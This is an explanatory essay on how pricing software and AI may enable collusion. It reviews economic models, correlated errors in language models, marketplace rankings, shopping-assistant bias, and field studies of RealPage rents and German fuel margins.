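In the running example, suppose the vendor charges no fee, clients must follow its prices, and every firm is free to stay out. If demand is the same in every segment, the software is useless and the vendor can't raise the average price above 4 without losing clients. If demand is 9 or 11, it can raise the average to 4.47, and if demand is 8 or 12, to 4.94. At 4.94, clients and outsiders both earn 20.94, so the cartel holds together without any threat of a later price war. At any higher price, a firm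 would earn more by staying out.

It is harder to tell whether a vendor is helping competitors collude when its pricing advice is good. If competitors pay for advice that is no better than what they could work out themselves, Harrington finds the arrangement inherently suspicious, because coordination is the only plausible thing they are buying. If the advice is good, each firm has an innocent reason to subscribe, but a cartel built around the software would also be more profitable. Harrington uses the difference between his two kinds of model as the basis for a statistical test. Clients' prices should rise as more firms subscribe if there is an agreement, while their average price should not change if there is none.

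### Why good forecasts can hurt a cartel

Better information has helped the cartel in the cases so far, but a predictable boom also tempts its members to undercut, as in the introduction's example. *Collusion by Algorithm* (Miklós-Thal and Tucker, 2019) studies sellers who compete repeatedly while demand rises and falls, and who all receive a forecast before setting their prices. Better forecasts raise the sellers' profit by letting them fit the collusive price to demand, but also strengthen the temptation to undercut.

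In a second example, two firms sell identical products that cost nothing to make. Buyers purchase s − p units in total, where p is the lower of the two prices. They buy only from the cheaper firm, or equally from both if the prices are the same. In each period s is 8, 10 or 12, with equal probability. A firm that undercuts takes the whole market for one period, after which the price drops to zero for good. The discount factor δ is 0.55, so the firms are only moderately patient.

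If the firms know nothing about current demand, they can both charge 5 in every period, which is the best single price for a cartel. A firm that cheated would gain 12.5 now but lose future profits worth 15.3.

If both firms see demand perfectly, they would like to charge 4, 5 and 6, as a monopolist would. But at a price of 6 in a boom, a firm that cheated would gain 18 and give up only 15.7, so the firms can't sustain that price. The most profitable arrangement they can sustain is to charge 3.2 in booms, which reduces the gain from cheating. This is lower than the price they charge when demand is weak. The economists Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner described such "price wars during booms" in 1986.

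| What the firms know | Price at s = 8 | Price at s = 10 | Price at s = 12 | Average joint profit | Average buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about current demand | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25.0 | 13.8 |
| Exact demand | 4 | 5 | 3.2 | 23.1 | 19.7 |
| Only whether demand is weak | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 25.5 | 13.1 |
| *Monopolist that sees demand* | *4* | *5* | *6* | *25.7* | *12.8* |

In the first two rows, perfect forecasts reduce the cartel's profit and make buyers much better off, which is the effect Miklós-Thal and Tucker have in mind. In their later article *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2024), they explain that this happens when firms are moderately patient. Very patient firms won't cheat even in a predictable boom, so better forecasts make their collusion more profitable. Miklós-Thal and Tucker worry more about software that pegs a seller's price to its competitors' prices.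 According to the Justice Department, RealPage's software did some of both, since it forecast demand and also kept each building's position in its market. The 2024 article discloses that Tucker has consulted for many technology companies.

### Hiding the good news

The third row of the table shows an adviser that has exact information about demand but tells the firms only whether demand is weak. When told that it isn't, the firms know only that s is 10 or 12, so they expect 11 on average and charge 5.5. A firm can no longer wait to cheat until demand is strongest. Cheating would gain it about 15.1 on average, less than the 15.6 it would give up, so the cartel holds. It earns nearly as much as a monopolist would, and buyers are worse off than if the firms had known nothing about demand.

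Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, prove that the best policy for such a cartel always uses a demand cutoff. When demand is below the cutoff, the adviser reveals its exact level and recommends the monopoly price. When demand is above the cutoff, the adviser reveals only that it is high and recommends the price a monopolist would charge if it knew only that. Depending on how patient the firms are, the cutoff can be so low that the adviser never reveals the level of demand, or so high that it always does.

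This policy makes prices rigid when demand is strong, because one price covers every level of demand above the cutoff. At some of those levels, the price is higher than a monopolist would charge. In the example, a monopolist would charge 5 when s is 10, but the cartel charges 5.5 and earns slightly less in that period than it could have. The cartel accepts this loss because the same secrecy lets it charge 5.5 instead of 3.2 when s is 12.

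Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that the adviser observes demand before the clients do and sends them all the same message. They show that the adviser should disclose more when demand has recently been weak, if weak periods tend to follow one another. Clients then expect to gain less from cheating, so the adviser can tell them more without prompting them to cheat.

### What the disagreement depends on

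Miklós-Thal and Tucker called their findings "somewhat reassuring" for competition authorities. Sugaya and Wolitzky quote that phrase and reply that they can offer no such reassurance. They agree with Miklós-Thal and Tucker about why a forecast tempts firms to cheat, but the two models differ in who controls the forecast. In Miklós-Thal and Tucker's model, every seller receives the full forecast, which reasonably describes firms that each buy a forecasting tool. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, an adviser decides what its clients learn in order to protect the cartel.

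In the second example, secrecy helps the firms collude only if their patience, δ, is between 0.5 and about 0.58. Below that range they can't collude at all, and above it they can charge monopoly prices even if they know everything, so the adviser doesn't need to hide anything. With ten firms, the range is roughly 0.90 to 0.93. A firm that changes its prices daily and notices a rival's cut the next morning has a δ very close to 1, so a small group of such firms could probably collude with or without secrecy. Secrecy matters more when there are many firms or when demand varies more than in the example.

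In an extension of their model, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that if the firms' products differ and demand is linear, as in the example with a competitive price of 4, the adviser does best by revealing everything. A small price cut then wins only some of a rival's customers, so booms are less of a threat to the cartel. But if full information is best for the cartel, better forecasts can't reduce its profit either. Apartments and hotel rooms do differ, so this weakens both the alarming result about secrecy and the reassuring one about forecasts. With identical products and limited capacity, the adviser may do best by hiding either the good news or the bad, depending on the details.

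A cartel's customers can benefit when its adviser has better information about costs, rather than demand. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that when demand is linear and the adviser has information about the firms' common cost, more accurate information leaves buyers better off on average, as long as the firms would have colluded anyway.

*Reduced Demand Uncertainty and the Sustainability of Collusion* (O'Connor and Wilson, 2019), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, finds that forecasting software has mixed effects on collusion. In its model, firms can't see each other's prices. Two kinds of shock can each reduce demand, and if both happen at once, nobody buys anything. A firm that sells nothing therefore can't tell whether demand disappeared or a rival undercut it, so the cartel has to start a temporary price war in either case. Forecasting software makes one of the two shocks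 predictable. When the firms know that this shock isn't coming, a firm with no sales can be certain that its rival cheated. But the software also shows each firm when cheating would be most profitable.

O'Connor and Wilson find that the software can make collusion possible where it wasn't before, and can end collusion that used to work. Across nearly four million combinations of assumptions with linear demand, buyers' surplus fell by about 4 percent on average, and buyers gained only where the software ended collusion.

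Those calculations assume that the cartel either charges monopoly prices or gives up colluding. When O'Connor and Wilson let it choose other prices, they no longer found any case in which better forecasts ended collusion, although buyers still gained in some cases because the cartel charged less. This is a serious qualification, because real cartels can settle for a lower price. The firms in the second example do so when they charge 3.2 in a boom.

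Other work also finds that forecasts can help or hurt a cartel. Martin and Rasch (2022) study firms that can cut prices secretly, and find that profits first fall and then rise as forecasts improve. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) finds that self-learning pricing programs still sustain high profits when they can observe demand, but those that put less weight on future profits cut prices in booms, as Rotemberg and Saloner's theory predicts.

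### Which model fits RealPage?

Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that their model fits RealPage reasonably well. RealPage had better data than its clients, gave them recommended rents instead of the data, and worked hard to get clients to accept the recommendations. It would not provide details about specific competitors even when a client asked. It told one property owner that this was because of the risk of "potential pricing collusion", and Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that RealPage withheld information to stop clients from undercutting. A vendor that sells data-based advice would also have an ordinary commercial reason not to give the data away.

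The predicted pattern of prices is a harder test for the model, which predicts that prices vary freely when demand is weak and stay fixed when it is strong. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a study of apartment rents, which found that landlords using the software cut rents sharply during the financial crisis and charged modestly more than other landlords in normal years. But RealPage advertised that its software helped clients "avoid the race to the bottom in down markets", which sounds more like rigid prices when demand is weak. Sugaya and Wolitzky answer that such rents were high compared with competitive rents, but not compared with what a less informed cartel would have charged. RealPage's "governor" rule also seems to conflict with their prediction, since it let rents rise on good days and held them steady on bad ones. However, the rule dealt with daily changes, and the model may be a better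 guide to longer swings.

In Harrington and Ortner's model, the vendor hides nothing, partly because they assume a different kind of demand. At any time, demand is strong in some segments and weak in others, but the total never changes. A client that cheats does so in every segment at once, so the vendor has no especially tempting period to conceal. Their model suits a vendor whose advantage is knowing which neighbourhood is popular this month, while Sugaya and Wolitzky's suits one that knows before its clients do that demand is surging across the whole city. RealPage could have learned both kinds of information from its data.

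The two models also differ in who might undercut the clients. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that every firm in the market is a client, so they leave out the outsiders who keep Harrington and Ortner's vendor from adding a markup. They consider this the most important gap between their model and the apartment market. They cite an estimate that most apartment buildings used pricing software in only 18 percent of local market segments. In the other 82 percent, many landlords who weren't using the software could have undercut a cartel run through it.

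## Coordination without pooled data

Rivals' prices can rise together even if no adviser combines their private data. The rivals' software may misjudge the same customers, competing vendors may learn not to undercut each other's clients, and an online marketplace may stop showing sellers who cut their prices.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Many firms have one standard price and use software to decide which customers get a discount. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two such firms selling the same product. Each firm's software offers the discount to customers it predicts would not pay the standard price. Ride-hailing apps that send coupons to some riders work roughly like this.

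Suppose the standard price is 3, the discounted price is 1, and the product costs nothing to make. Three-quarters of customers would pay up to 3, and the rest would pay at most 1. If the firms offer different prices to a customer who would pay 3, that customer takes the lower price 90 percent of the time.

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so Jo and colleagues define correlation by shared mistakes. The models' mistakes are unrelated at a correlation of 0, while at 1, equally accurate models make the same prediction about every customer, as they would if both firms used the same software.

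| Firms' models | Customers willing to pay 3 who do | Other customers who buy nothing | Profit per firm, per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, 60% accurate | 41% | 16% | 0.79 |
| Shared, 60% accurate | 60% | 40% | 0.90 |
| Separate, 70% accurate | 53% | 9% | 0.89 |

When two firms use separate models, a customer who is refused a discount by one often gets it from the other, but when they share a model, the second firm always gives the same answer as the first. Some customers then pay more, and others who would have bought at a price of 1 don't buy. Jo and colleagues prove that consumers always become worse off as the correlation between the models rises, provided the models are imperfect and both firms keep following them.

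Firms do not always gain. A firm that charges 3 wants its rival to charge 3 as well, because otherwise it loses most of its customers. But a firm that charges 1 also wants its rival to charge 3, and a shared model rules that out. Let R be the standard profit per sale divided by the discounted one, and θ the share of customers willing to pay the standard price. Firms prefer correlated models if the chance that a willing customer takes the dearer of two offers is below

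(Rθ − 1) / (2θ(R − 1)).

In the example this is about 42 percent; at 50 percent, customers would ignore price. Correlation is therefore most attractive to firms when their customers are most sensitive to price.

Firms may even prefer a worse model. In the table, they earn slightly more from a shared model that is 60 percent accurate than from separate ones that are 70 percent accurate. The separate models would have to be about 71 percent accurate to earn them as much (Jo and colleagues put the figure at 72). Once both firms use the shared model, neither gains by switching alone. Getting both to adopt it is harder, because the first firm to do so loses money until its rival follows.

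The model is less informative about how high prices would go. With the 60 percent model, the two firms could earn 1.125 each by ignoring the software and never offering a discount, and neither would gain by deviating alone. Jo and colleagues exclude such outcomes by studying only cases in which both firms follow their models. They also fix both prices, so a firm can't compete by offering a slightly better discount.

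To test whether ordinary software could produce these incentives, the researchers simulated two firms that used Californian census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for willingness to pay. The firms trained their models on data about different people and chose between two standard methods. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were more accurate. Logistic regression, a simpler weighted formula, depended less on which people were in the training data, so the two firms' models made more similar mistakes. When the standard price was much higher than the discounted one and customers were price-sensitive, both firms earned more with logistic regression.

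In a second test, one firm had data from Texas and the other from Florida. Both could mix in Californian data with a quarter of its labels scrambled. When a standard sale earned six times as much as a discounted one and customers were price-sensitive, the firms settled on taking 90 and 70 percent of their training data from this inferior shared source.

Neither test involved real prices or purchases, and Jo and colleagues tuned the forests to be the more accurate option. But the tests show that firms using the same method or buying the same dataset can end up with correlated models without seeing each other's records.

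### How alike are language models?

When two shopkeepers ask a chatbot what to charge, neither has chosen a method or a dataset, so any similarity in the suggested prices has to come from the chatbot. Using chatbots from different companies may not make the prices much less similar. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random picks would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

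The discount model depends on how often both AI models are wrong about the same customer. Kim and colleagues' correlation doesn't quite measure this, because they looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, come closer by including every case in which at least one of the two models was wrong. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks and subtracted the overlap expected by chance, given each model's error rate and how likely models were to choose each wrong answer. The models' mistakes still overlapped more than chance would predict. This excess averaged about 17 percent of the possible maximum for the pairs whose writing shared the most patterns, and about 9 percent for the pairs that shared the fewest.

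Consulting several chatbots is a poor remedy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent of questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The models' confidence doesn't give much warning either. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

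None of these tests involved setting prices. The closest to a market decision is a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of that gap is harmless, since good recruiters would also agree about many applicants. Experiments in which different language models set prices in competition with each other are better evidence of whether their prices align.

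### Vendors that compete with each other

Ezrachi and Stucke argue that competition may not return even if firms avoid sharing an adviser with their rivals. They imagine four vendors that each set prices for 25,000 petrol stations in the north-eastern United States. The stations are too numerous and too different to collude tacitly by themselves, but the four vendors can easily watch one another. If one vendor starts cutting its clients' prices, the other three can undercut those stations in selected towns and keep prices high elsewhere. Each vendor then learns that cutting prices is unprofitable. Ezrachi and Stucke call this secondary algorithmic tacit collusion, because it arises in the secondary market for pricing services.

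The argument is strongest for identical products. Suppose n sellers share a market equally, and any of them can take all of it for one period by undercutting. They can sustain a high price only if their patience, δ, is at least 1 − 1/n. A hundred independent stations need a δ of 0.99, while four vendors acting for them need only 0.75.

Ezrachi and Stucke also apply the argument to differentiated products such as apartments, where having fewer decision-makers may matter much less. In the earlier example with a competitive price of 4 and a collusive price of 5.5, many independent firms need a δ of about 0.53, while four vendors that each maximise their own clients' joint profit need 0.52. In such a market, vendors would have to help collusion mainly by finding a high price and noticing price cuts quickly.

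Four vendors of this kind would raise prices somewhat even while competing, to 4.27 in the example, because each would stop its own clients from undercutting one another. But this happens only if a vendor treats its clients as a group. Harrington and Ortner's vendor doesn't, because a higher average price makes its service harder to sell.

To collude, each vendor must also see the prices that the others' clients charge, respond quickly, and know which vendor serves which seller. The first two conditions hold well for petrol stations, whose prices are public and easy to change. In apartment markets, a vendor that did not pool data would see little beyond advertised rents. The third condition is doubtful in both markets. Vendors may publicise their largest clients, but it is probably harder to find out which vendor sets prices for a small independent station.

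Vendors also have a reason to cheat that their clients lack, which is to win more clients. If one of the four vendors in the example undercuts the others, its clients earn 21.9 each while other vendors' clients earn 19.2, and it could advertise the difference. Ezrachi and Stucke point out that fuel-pricing vendors do advertise higher profits, and suggest that this marketing also signals to other vendors that the advertiser doesn't want a price war. But the vendors could equally be advertising higher profits just because that appeals to petrol stations.

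They accept that slow detection, or a maverick with enough capacity and a different strategy, could break the arrangement. They reply that a sophisticated maverick would learn that undercutting is unprofitable. This assumes that the vendors can already punish undercutting effectively, and a discounter with lower costs might still profit from it.

The evidence is limited. Ezrachi and Stucke cite a study of German petrol stations, but acknowledge that it did not focus on which vendor each station used. The higher margins it found could therefore have come from stations sharing a vendor or from each station's own software. They also cite work by the economists Marcel Wieting and Geza Sapi on about 2,800 popular products on Bol.com, a Dutch and Belgian marketplace where sellers used at least six pricing services. Among products with three to five sellers, the price of the most prominent offer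 rose by about 4 percent when two sellers used a pricing service, and by less than 0.5 percent when only one did. With six to eight sellers and two users, it rose by 0.78 percent, and with nine or more sellers it fell.

That pattern fits tacit collusion among the sellers better than it fits the secondary kind. Ezrachi and Stucke's main claim is that collusion between vendors can survive when there are many sellers, but on Bol.com the effect disappeared as the number of sellers grew. Their theory is plausible for petrol and still speculative for most other markets.

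### Rankings that punish price cuts

Sellers on online marketplaces usually set their own prices, but the marketplace decides which products shoppers see. Xu, Lee and Tan (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, simulate a marketplace that has three sellers and shows each shopper only two of their products. Each seller uses Q-learning, a method that tries different prices and gradually favours those that have been profitable. The simulated shoppers follow a model fitted to real hotel searches on the travel site Expedia. Sellers can charge between 0.5 and 2.59, and each of the 50 runs lasts three million periods.

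Xu and colleagues changed only the goal of the ranking:

| Goal of the ranking | Average price | Revenue per seller | Shoppers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest revenue | 2.38 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| None (random display) | 1.66 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Highest shopper utility | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

Under the revenue-maximising ranking, a seller that cuts its price from the collusive level brings the platform less revenue each time its product is shown, so the platform shows that product less often and rivals' products more often. The platform punishes the price cut on behalf of the other sellers, who earn more during the punishment instead of losing money in a price war. Under the utility-maximising ranking, a cheaper product gets more exposure, so undercutting is more profitable than usual.

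Xu and colleagues obtained similar results with simpler seller software that considers only the current period and doesn't plan ahead. This suggests that the high price may not be collusive in the strict sense. If the platform's ranking makes a high price each seller's best choice in the current period, then that price is the competitive one under the rules the platform has set. Shoppers pay the high price either way, but an investigator looking for signs of collusion among the sellers might find none.

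The average price of 2.38 is close to the highest price the simulation allows, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. Real platforms also have a reason to keep shoppers happy, because unhappy shoppers leave. When Xu and colleagues based the ranking on a mix of the two goals, prices changed steadily with the weight on each.

A ranking that serves shoppers can become less effective at keeping prices down if it shows too many products. When the utility-maximising platform showed one, two or all three products, the average price was 0.69, 0.91 and 1.31 respectively. Shoppers were best off when it showed two. When it showed all three, an expensive seller's product was still visible, and the seller could rely on customers who happened to prefer it. When the products were identical apart from price, shoppers were best off seeing all three.

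### Shopping assistants with predictable weaknesses

Rankings may matter even more when an AI assistant does the shopping. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a test in which the language model Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a page 77 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed similar patterns. People have such biases too, but theirs vary from person to person, whereas millions of shoppers who use the same assistant share its bias.

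Affonso simulates six sellers, a platform and a biased assistant. The platform learns how much weight to give sellers' payments instead of quality in its ranking, and whether to use badges and decoy products. The sellers learn how much to pay and how far to tailor their descriptions to the assistant. Affonso compares consumer surplus (the quality of the chosen product minus its price) with the surplus in a market where the platform ranks by quality and sellers don't manipulate anything.

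| Who learns | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

When the platform ranks by quality, sellers' tactics help buyers slightly, because the best sellers have the largest margins and can spend the most on their descriptions. When the platform sells the top positions, sellers of worse products can pay to get their products in front of the assistant. With fixed rankings, sellers' tactics did harm only when the ranking depended entirely on payments.

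Most of the harm comes from the assistant's preference for products near the top, which alone reduces consumer surplus by 29.4 percent. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Affonso's assistant is a formula rather than a language model, and it gives position roughly nine times as much weight as quality and price. He based this weighting on the test above, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. With an unbiased assistant, the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

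Affonso calls the result "vertical tacit collusion", but it lacks the usual features of collusion. A formula sets prices, and they never rise. Neither the platform nor the sellers show any restraint for the other to respond to, and the sellers' profits fall. The result is better understood as several firms exploiting the same weakness. A platform that also learned to favour high prices, as in Xu and colleagues' simulation, could do more damage, but neither study tests that combination.

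### What a ban on sharing data would leave

A ban on sharing competitors' data would not affect rankings or the biases of shopping assistants, because a marketplace needs only posted prices and its own sales records. It also would not affect models that are similar because they learned from public data or came from the same few AI companies. It would, however, prevent firms from becoming alike by training on one another's private records.

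A ban's effect on competing vendors would depend on the market. Petrol vendors could still follow each other's prices from public listings, so secondary collusion would remain possible there. Apartment vendors would no longer see the rents tenants actually pay, so they would find it much harder to notice when another vendor's clients offered a discount.

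## Measured effects on rents and fuel prices

Firms that use pricing software may charge more because the software helps them coordinate with competitors, because it estimates demand better than their managers did, or because they would have charged more even without it. Field studies of apartments, petrol stations and online shops have had mixed success in separating these explanations.

### Rents in a recession and a recovery

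The most detailed study of rents is Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026). It uses annual records of asking rents and occupancy in 50 US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019, covering 37,216 buildings by 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim searched conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out which management companies had adopted pricing software, and when. By 2019 these companies ran about a third of the apartments, and nearly all of the companies used YieldStar or Lease Rent Options (LRO). RealPage, which already owned YieldStar, bought LRO in December 2017.

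Calder-Wang and Kim measured how a building's rent changed after adoption, compared with buildings in the same metropolitan area and price range that never adopted. Directly comparing adopters' rents with everyone else's would be misleading, because adopters' buildings were about 15 years newer on average, were twice as likely to be in the top quality class, and had rents roughly 27 percent higher.

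A recession helps distinguish better forecasting from coordination. A landlord whose software detects weak demand early will cut rents sooner than others, while a cartel would try to keep rents up. In 2009, landlords using the software charged about 4 percent less than comparable landlords. In 2015, during the recovery, they charged 2.7 percent more and had slightly more vacancies. On a rent of $1,700, their tenants would have saved about $63 a month in 2009 and paid about $46 extra in 2015.

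The rent cuts are good evidence that the software made landlords respond faster to demand. The later increases are harder to interpret, because either better forecasting or coordination would produce them. The evidence on occupancy is weaker than the evidence on rents. Faster cuts should have filled more apartments in 2009, but the estimated gain was only 0.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Calder-Wang and Kim found a small fall in occupancy, also within the margin of error, when they instead predicted adoption from each management company's use of the software in other cities.

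### When the neighbours use the same software

Calder-Wang and Kim next compared adopters in different neighbourhoods of the same metropolitan area. If the software only helps landlords follow demand, then as more of their neighbours adopt it, adopters' rents and occupancy should rise or fall together. In a boom, for example, fewer nearby landlords are slow to raise rents, so adopters can charge more and still fill more apartments. If landlords are coordinating, rents should rise and occupancy fall, because the group gives up some tenants to earn more from the rest.

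The data fit the second pattern. When YieldStar's share of the apartments in a small neighbourhood rose by 10 percentage points, its users' rents rose by about 0.4 percent and their occupancy fell by 0.4 points. For LRO, the figures were 0.7 percent and 0.6 points. In both cases, the other program's share made no clear difference. When neighbourhoods were defined more broadly, the YieldStar effect was no longer statistically significant.

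Rising costs could produce the same pattern. If the software spread fastest in neighbourhoods where buildings were becoming more expensive to run, landlords there would have charged more and filled fewer apartments even without coordinating.

### Working backwards from rents to costs

A high price alone can't show whether firms are colluding or just have high costs, so Calder-Wang and Kim tested which theory of pricing implies more plausible costs. With data on many buildings, a researcher can calculate the costs that each theory implies and check whether they make sense. The cost of running an apartment shouldn't depend on how many similar apartments are nearby. If assuming competition implies higher costs wherever a building has many close rivals on the same software, the extra cost is probably a collusive markup.

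The calculation depends on how tenants respond to rents, which Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for ten cities. If a typical building alone raises its rent by 1 percent, it loses about 3 percent of its tenants. If every building in the database does so, they lose only about 1.3 percent, a difference that coordinating landlords could exploit.

Calder-Wang and Kim found that, among YieldStar's users and among LRO's users, joint profit maximisation fitted the data from before the acquisition better than competition did. They found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For the period after the acquisition, their test favoured partial coordination, but it couldn't distinguish full coordination among all the users from competition. RealPage kept running the two programs separately, which may explain this result.

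The evidence for coordination has become firmer over time. *Coordinated vs Efficient Prices* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2023), a preliminary version, found results that favoured coordination only if landlords without software priced efficiently, an assumption the two economists doubted. The newer test of adopters' behaviour does not depend on how other landlords set rents.

The test's weakest assumption is that the features of nearby rival buildings are unrelated to any cost changes the model leaves out, which nobody can check directly. The test also shows only which of two theories fits better. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that software could reach the same high rents by mistake, for instance by underestimating how many tenants will leave when the rent goes up.

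The evidence of coordination is about as strong among LRO's users as among YieldStar's, even though LRO relied mainly on what its clients typed in about their competitors. This is surprising if pooled data is what makes coordination possible. Landlords may be able to coordinate through a common program without pooling private data, or the test may be picking up something else that users of the same program share, such as a bias in how it estimates demand. In either case, the study is poor evidence that banning pooled data would by itself lower rents.

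### What it costs a household

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $24.90 a month to the average adopter's rent in 2019. They also calculate what the markup would be if all of RealPage's users coordinated fully across both programs. The table compares these figures with a December 2024 estimate by the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

| Estimate | Extra rent per month | Share of rent | Extra rent per year |
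|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, 2019 | $25 | 1.4% | $299 |
| The same, if users of both programs coordinated | $53 | 3.0% | $637 |
| Council of Economic Advisers, 2023 | $70 | 4% | $840 |

A household that rented an affected apartment for five years would lose about $1,500 by the first estimate and $4,200 by the last. Both figures leave out the effect of better forecasting, which can raise or lower rents, so neither is the software's total effect on rent.

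An extra $25 a month on each of the roughly 4.2 million apartments priced with the software comes to about $1.26 billion a year, although Calder-Wang and Kim state $1.5 billion. The cost to renters could be higher, because landlords without the software can also charge more when their competitors do.

The markup may be modest partly because apartment buildings are usually nearly full. When one landlord raises rents, rivals with few vacancies can't take in many of the tenants who leave. Landlords therefore take few tenants from each other even when they set rents independently, so they have less to gain by coordinating.

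### The White House estimate

The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that pricing algorithms cost renters $3.8 billion in extra rent in 2023. The cost varied widely between cities, mostly because use of the software varied. Axios' *Pricing software raises Houston-area rent, report finds* (2025) reports extra rent of $83 a month for Houston.

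The Council did not test whether landlords coordinated. It assumed that they did, citing Calder-Wang and Kim, and calculated what coordination would cost. The method, which the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) describes, starts with how sensitive tenants are to rent. An earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study had found that a 1 percent increase loses a single building 4.79 percent of its tenants, but costs all apartments together only 1.93 percent. The Council drew a straight line between these two numbers. If a share s of apartments uses the same software, a joint increase of 1 percent loses the group

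4.79 − 2.86s

percent of its tenants.

Suppose the rent is $1,800 and a quarter of apartments use one program. The landlords using it would together lose about 4.08 percent of their tenants for each 1 percent increase in rent. Under a standard pricing rule, a profit-maximising seller's markup, as a share of the price, is 1 divided by 4.08. That gives a markup of about $442 and a cost of $1,358. A landlord with the same cost who priced independently would lose 4.79 percent of tenants instead, and would charge $1,717. Coordination therefore adds an estimated $83 a month to the rent. The Council treated YieldStar's and LRO's users as separate groups, which makes its estimate lower than if they all coordinated.

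The straight line is probably the weakest part of the calculation. Calder-Wang and Kim's newer numbers, 3.00 and 1.30, would raise the answer in this example from $83 to $149, but their full model, which tracks where tenants go when they leave a building, gives only $25. Some of that gap arises because the full model keeps the two programs separate, but the shortcut also seems to exaggerate the market power of a quarter of the apartments.

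The Council acknowledged that it had only one average rent for each metropolitan area, and that its method would attribute to the software any coordination that landlords would have managed without it. According to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024), RealPage objected to the Council's assumptions and complained that the Council had never contacted it.

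Other critics thought readers misunderstood the size of the effect. The Council put the cost in San Diego at $99 a month, and one journalist described this as what the city's renters were paying. Erdmann, who writes a housing newsletter, pointed out that the figure applied only to the 22 percent of the market that used the software. Averaged across the whole market, the cost was about $22 a month.

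In *Every Causal Claim is a Counterfactual*, Resnikoff (2026) makes a similar point about Washington, D.C., where the median rent rose by 59 percent between 2001 and 2018. RealPage had advertised that its products raised revenue by 2 to 7 percent. Even if the software had raised every rent in the city by 7 percent, the median would still have risen by about 49 percent without it. This is a good argument against blaming the housing shortage on software, but an overcharge of $840 a year would still harm a tenant.

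A federal court approved a settlement with renters worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That equals about three and a half months of the nationwide cost that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate, or five weeks of the cost that the Council estimates. The settlement isn't a direct measure of the harm, because its size also depends on how each side rated its chances in court.

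### Petrol stations with and without a rival

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but there was no list of the stations that bought it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from prices. They looked for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes, in behaviour that software typically affects, such as how often a station changes its price. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

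A station may buy software because its local market is changing, and that change could also affect its margin (the difference between its price and its costs). Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station, since a decision for a whole chain is less likely to depend on any one station's local market.

In a comparison of stations with different numbers of local rivals, margins rose after adoption of the software only at stations that had competitors. A station with no nearby competitor has nobody to coordinate with, so a rise in its margin would have to come from some other effect of the software.

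In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that in markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28 percent when both did. If the software were simply better at pricing, a single adopter should have gained too. The increase is small for a driver. If the margin were 8 cents a litre, it would add about €1.12 to the cost of 50 litres.

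This is stronger evidence of weaker competition than a general rise in margins would be, but it depends on identifying the adopters correctly. A break in a station's pricing could also come from a new manager or a new policy at headquarters. The comparison rules out a policy of raising margins everywhere, which should have affected stations without rivals too, but not a policy of competing less aggressively with nearby stations.

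Because the study did not focus on which vendor each station used, it also can't show whether a shared adviser was responsible.

### Price cuts and resets online

Online sellers often use repricing tools, which change prices automatically according to rules such as "undercut the cheapest rival by a cent". The economist Leon Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that when sellers start using these tools, their own prices at first fall by about 17 percent and market prices by about 10 percent.

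Repricing companies then developed "resetting" strategies to escape such price wars. A seller sets its program to raise its price sharply at regular intervals, hoping competitors will follow. A rival's program that always undercuts by a cent will automatically raise its own price to a cent below the new one. The two programs then undercut each other again until the next reset. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, Musolff found that prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent after a seller adopted resetting.

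If a market went through both stages, a price of $100 would fall to about $90 and then rise to about $101. These figures are rough because the two estimates cover different sets of markets. In Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle of cuts and resets is the price a monopolist would charge, so prices could rise much further if resetting, which was still rare in his data, became more common.

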